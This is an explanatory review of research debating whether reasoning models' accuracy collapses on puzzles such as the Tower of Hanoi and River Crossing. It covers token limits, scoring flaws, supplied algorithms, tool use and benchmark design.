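Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, that the experiments did not distinguish a failure to reason from a lack of room to write out the answer. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

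The limit does not explain a collapse at eight disks, because that solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models stop before reaching the limit, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could also explain the shorter reasoning traces, since a model that can apply the pattern can skip most of the working and go straight to the final list.

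Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A model that merely stopped too soon would leave an unfinished list of legal moves, so the reply is convincing for attempts that contain a wrong move. Scoring legal but unfinished lists separately would show how many of the other failures fit Lawsen's explanation.

Shojaee and colleagues also ruled out random token choice as the main cause of the collapse. When R1 always picked its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. But a model's most probable token can also be wrong, so this test does not rule out accumulated errors.

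Lawsen raises a separate problem with Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the scoring accepted any valid one. Finding a nearly shortest solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A model that followed the instructions may have worked on a much harder task than the one it was scored on.

### Giving the algorithm and accepting a program

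Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm to the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, which should have helped if the models failed because they could not find a method. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a solution.

This conclusion is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm determines every move. For Checker Jumping, however, the supplied algorithm is a backtracking search that tries each legal move in turn. With two checkers of each colour, it reaches three dead ends before finding the eight-move solution. A model that follows this algorithm still has to search, so the Checker Jumping result does not separate carrying out a plan from finding one.

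Lawsen instead asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 succeeded at a very high rate, each in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The answers show that the models could state the recursion, but success at 15 disks is no stronger evidence of ability than success at three would be, because the two programs differ only in one number. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data and that running one would reveal nothing about a model's own reasoning.

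The two results are compatible. If the models already knew the recursion, supplying it would not help them, and their failures would come from carrying it out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast on circuit problems. At large depths, two frontier models got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could write and run code. The code does the long computation, so the score with code mainly measures whether a model can specify the procedure.

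### River Crossing with solvable puzzles

The original River Crossing test included unsolvable puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The scoring counted every answer to them as a failure, even if the model correctly said the puzzle was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to five pairs or fewer. They maintain that their main finding stands, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

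In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, testing only solvable versions, ten times each. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle where the earlier models had collapsed. It also reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

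The 100-pair result sounds like a feat of planning, but a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. One pair can take another pair across, return together and fetch the next. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so every position is safe, and 197 crossings move everyone. With a boat for three, no such routine works, and the solver has to find a more complicated plan even for five pairs:

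| Puzzle | Moves | How the solver finds the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | Fixed rule |
| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for four | 197 | Fixed rule |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for four | 7 | Fixed rule |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for three | 11 | Search |

The last two rows are a good test of search, because their prompts can be identical except for the size of the boat. Answer length cannot explain much of the difference in accuracy, because a model that was 99% accurate per crossing would write out the two plans correctly 93% and 90% of the time.

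Gemini also wrote the most tokens on the puzzles with a boat for three. A model that answered from surface features, such as the number of pairs, probably would not write more for the smaller boat. The extra text suggests that Gemini was trying to search and often failed, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not analyse its traces step by step.

### One move at a time

To test whether output length caused the Hanoi failures, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves per prompt, starting each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves that shifted disks back and forth without making progress.

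This shows that the length of a single answer was not the only problem. The chance of a slip still builds up over the 255 moves, all of which have to be right. Starting from the middle may also make the puzzle harder, because the solver has to work out from the disks' positions how far the recursion has got.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) went further by giving models the best strategy and asking for each move in a new prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. If a model is usually right on each move, a majority vote among repeated answers can correct most of its mistakes.

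Voting did not always work in Checker Jumping, because the errors were concentrated on a few moves that the models usually got wrong. GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of games with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15, although the larger game takes 288 moves and the smaller 255. Accumulated slips would make the longer game harder, so they cannot explain this result. GPT-5.2 must have misapplied the strategy in positions that occur in the smaller game but not the larger one. The moves that caused trouble also differed between models.

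GPT-5.2 could still get the difficult moves right with a different method. Whenever its answers differed, Pushkin and Abbé had it write eight moves ahead, then combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. It solved every game with 15 or 16 checkers of each colour this way. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, so their limits at full effort may be higher.

### Nine puzzles at graded levels

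The April 2026 study *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. The levels run from 1 to 5 or 6, and a program checked the answers. The models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro did best, with about 80% of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with over 70%. Average accuracy fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4, but the limits varied by puzzle:

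| Puzzle | Results |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solved levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable; the others often failed from level 2 |
| Checker Jumping | Several models failed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Water Jug (measuring an exact volume with two jugs) | All solved levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4; none solved level 5 |
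| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1; none solved a higher level |

The study's central argument is that accuracy should decline gradually in a model that reasons and collapse abruptly in one that relies on heuristics. But its formula for the Tower of Hanoi with n disks raises the accuracy per move to the power 2^n − 1, so it predicts a sharp collapse even for a model that reasons faithfully. The study also applies "collapse" to incomplete answers and to answers the checking program could not read, both of which can occur without a failure of reasoning.

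GPT-5 Pro failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4 but stayed reliable on River Crossing, which requires search. Its Hanoi failure is therefore poor evidence that it cannot search. The comparison is rough because the levels are not on a common scale and their descriptions do not give the number of disks or pairs.

The published checking procedure for Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so some of the answers it passed may be invalid.

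### BeyondBench

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built two of the critics' demands into *BeyondBench*, which generates new problems for 44 tasks and has been used to test 101 models. A solver confirms that each problem has a solution and finds all the valid ones, so models do not lose marks for failing an impossible puzzle or giving a different correct answer. The benchmark also adjusts problem size to each model's output limit. The Tower of Hanoi has at most 8 disks for models limited to 32,000 tokens and at most 10 for those limited to 128,000.

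Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the ten hardest tasks, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama 3.3 70B 27%. These averages combine very different tasks, so they do not show the size at which a model starts to fail on any one puzzle. The benchmark also labels this whole group NP-complete, a class of problems that in general seem to need extensive search. But the group includes the Tower of Hanoi, which needs no search, and finding the order that multiplies a chain of matrices in the fewest operations, which has a fast algorithm.

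Removing tools lowered overall accuracy by 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5 mini and 44% for GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three. Scores with and without tools therefore measure different abilities, and reporting only one can make the gap between a small model and a large one look much bigger or smaller.

### What a collapse can show about method

A collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can show that a model does not carry out a long procedure reliably, but not that it is unable to search, because the puzzle requires no search. To find out whether the model's procedure changes with the number of disks, a tester could ask for the first 100 moves with 8, 10 and 12 disks. The correct answer is the same for all three, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance would mean that the number of disks affects how the model works.

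A collapse in River Crossing is better evidence about search, if a solver has confirmed that every puzzle has a solution. The tester could change only the boat size and check whether the model's errors are unsafe crossings, legal but incomplete plans, or false claims that no plan exists. Unsafe crossings would suggest that the model has trouble applying the rules, while false claims of impossibility would suggest that it stopped searching too soon. If a model wrote the four-seat routine for a boat with three seats, it would be relying on a familiar pattern.

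Both tests would need new runs. Stronger models have since replaced the newest ones in the studies above (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2), so the problem sizes at which those models failed do not show where the best models of late 2026 would fail.
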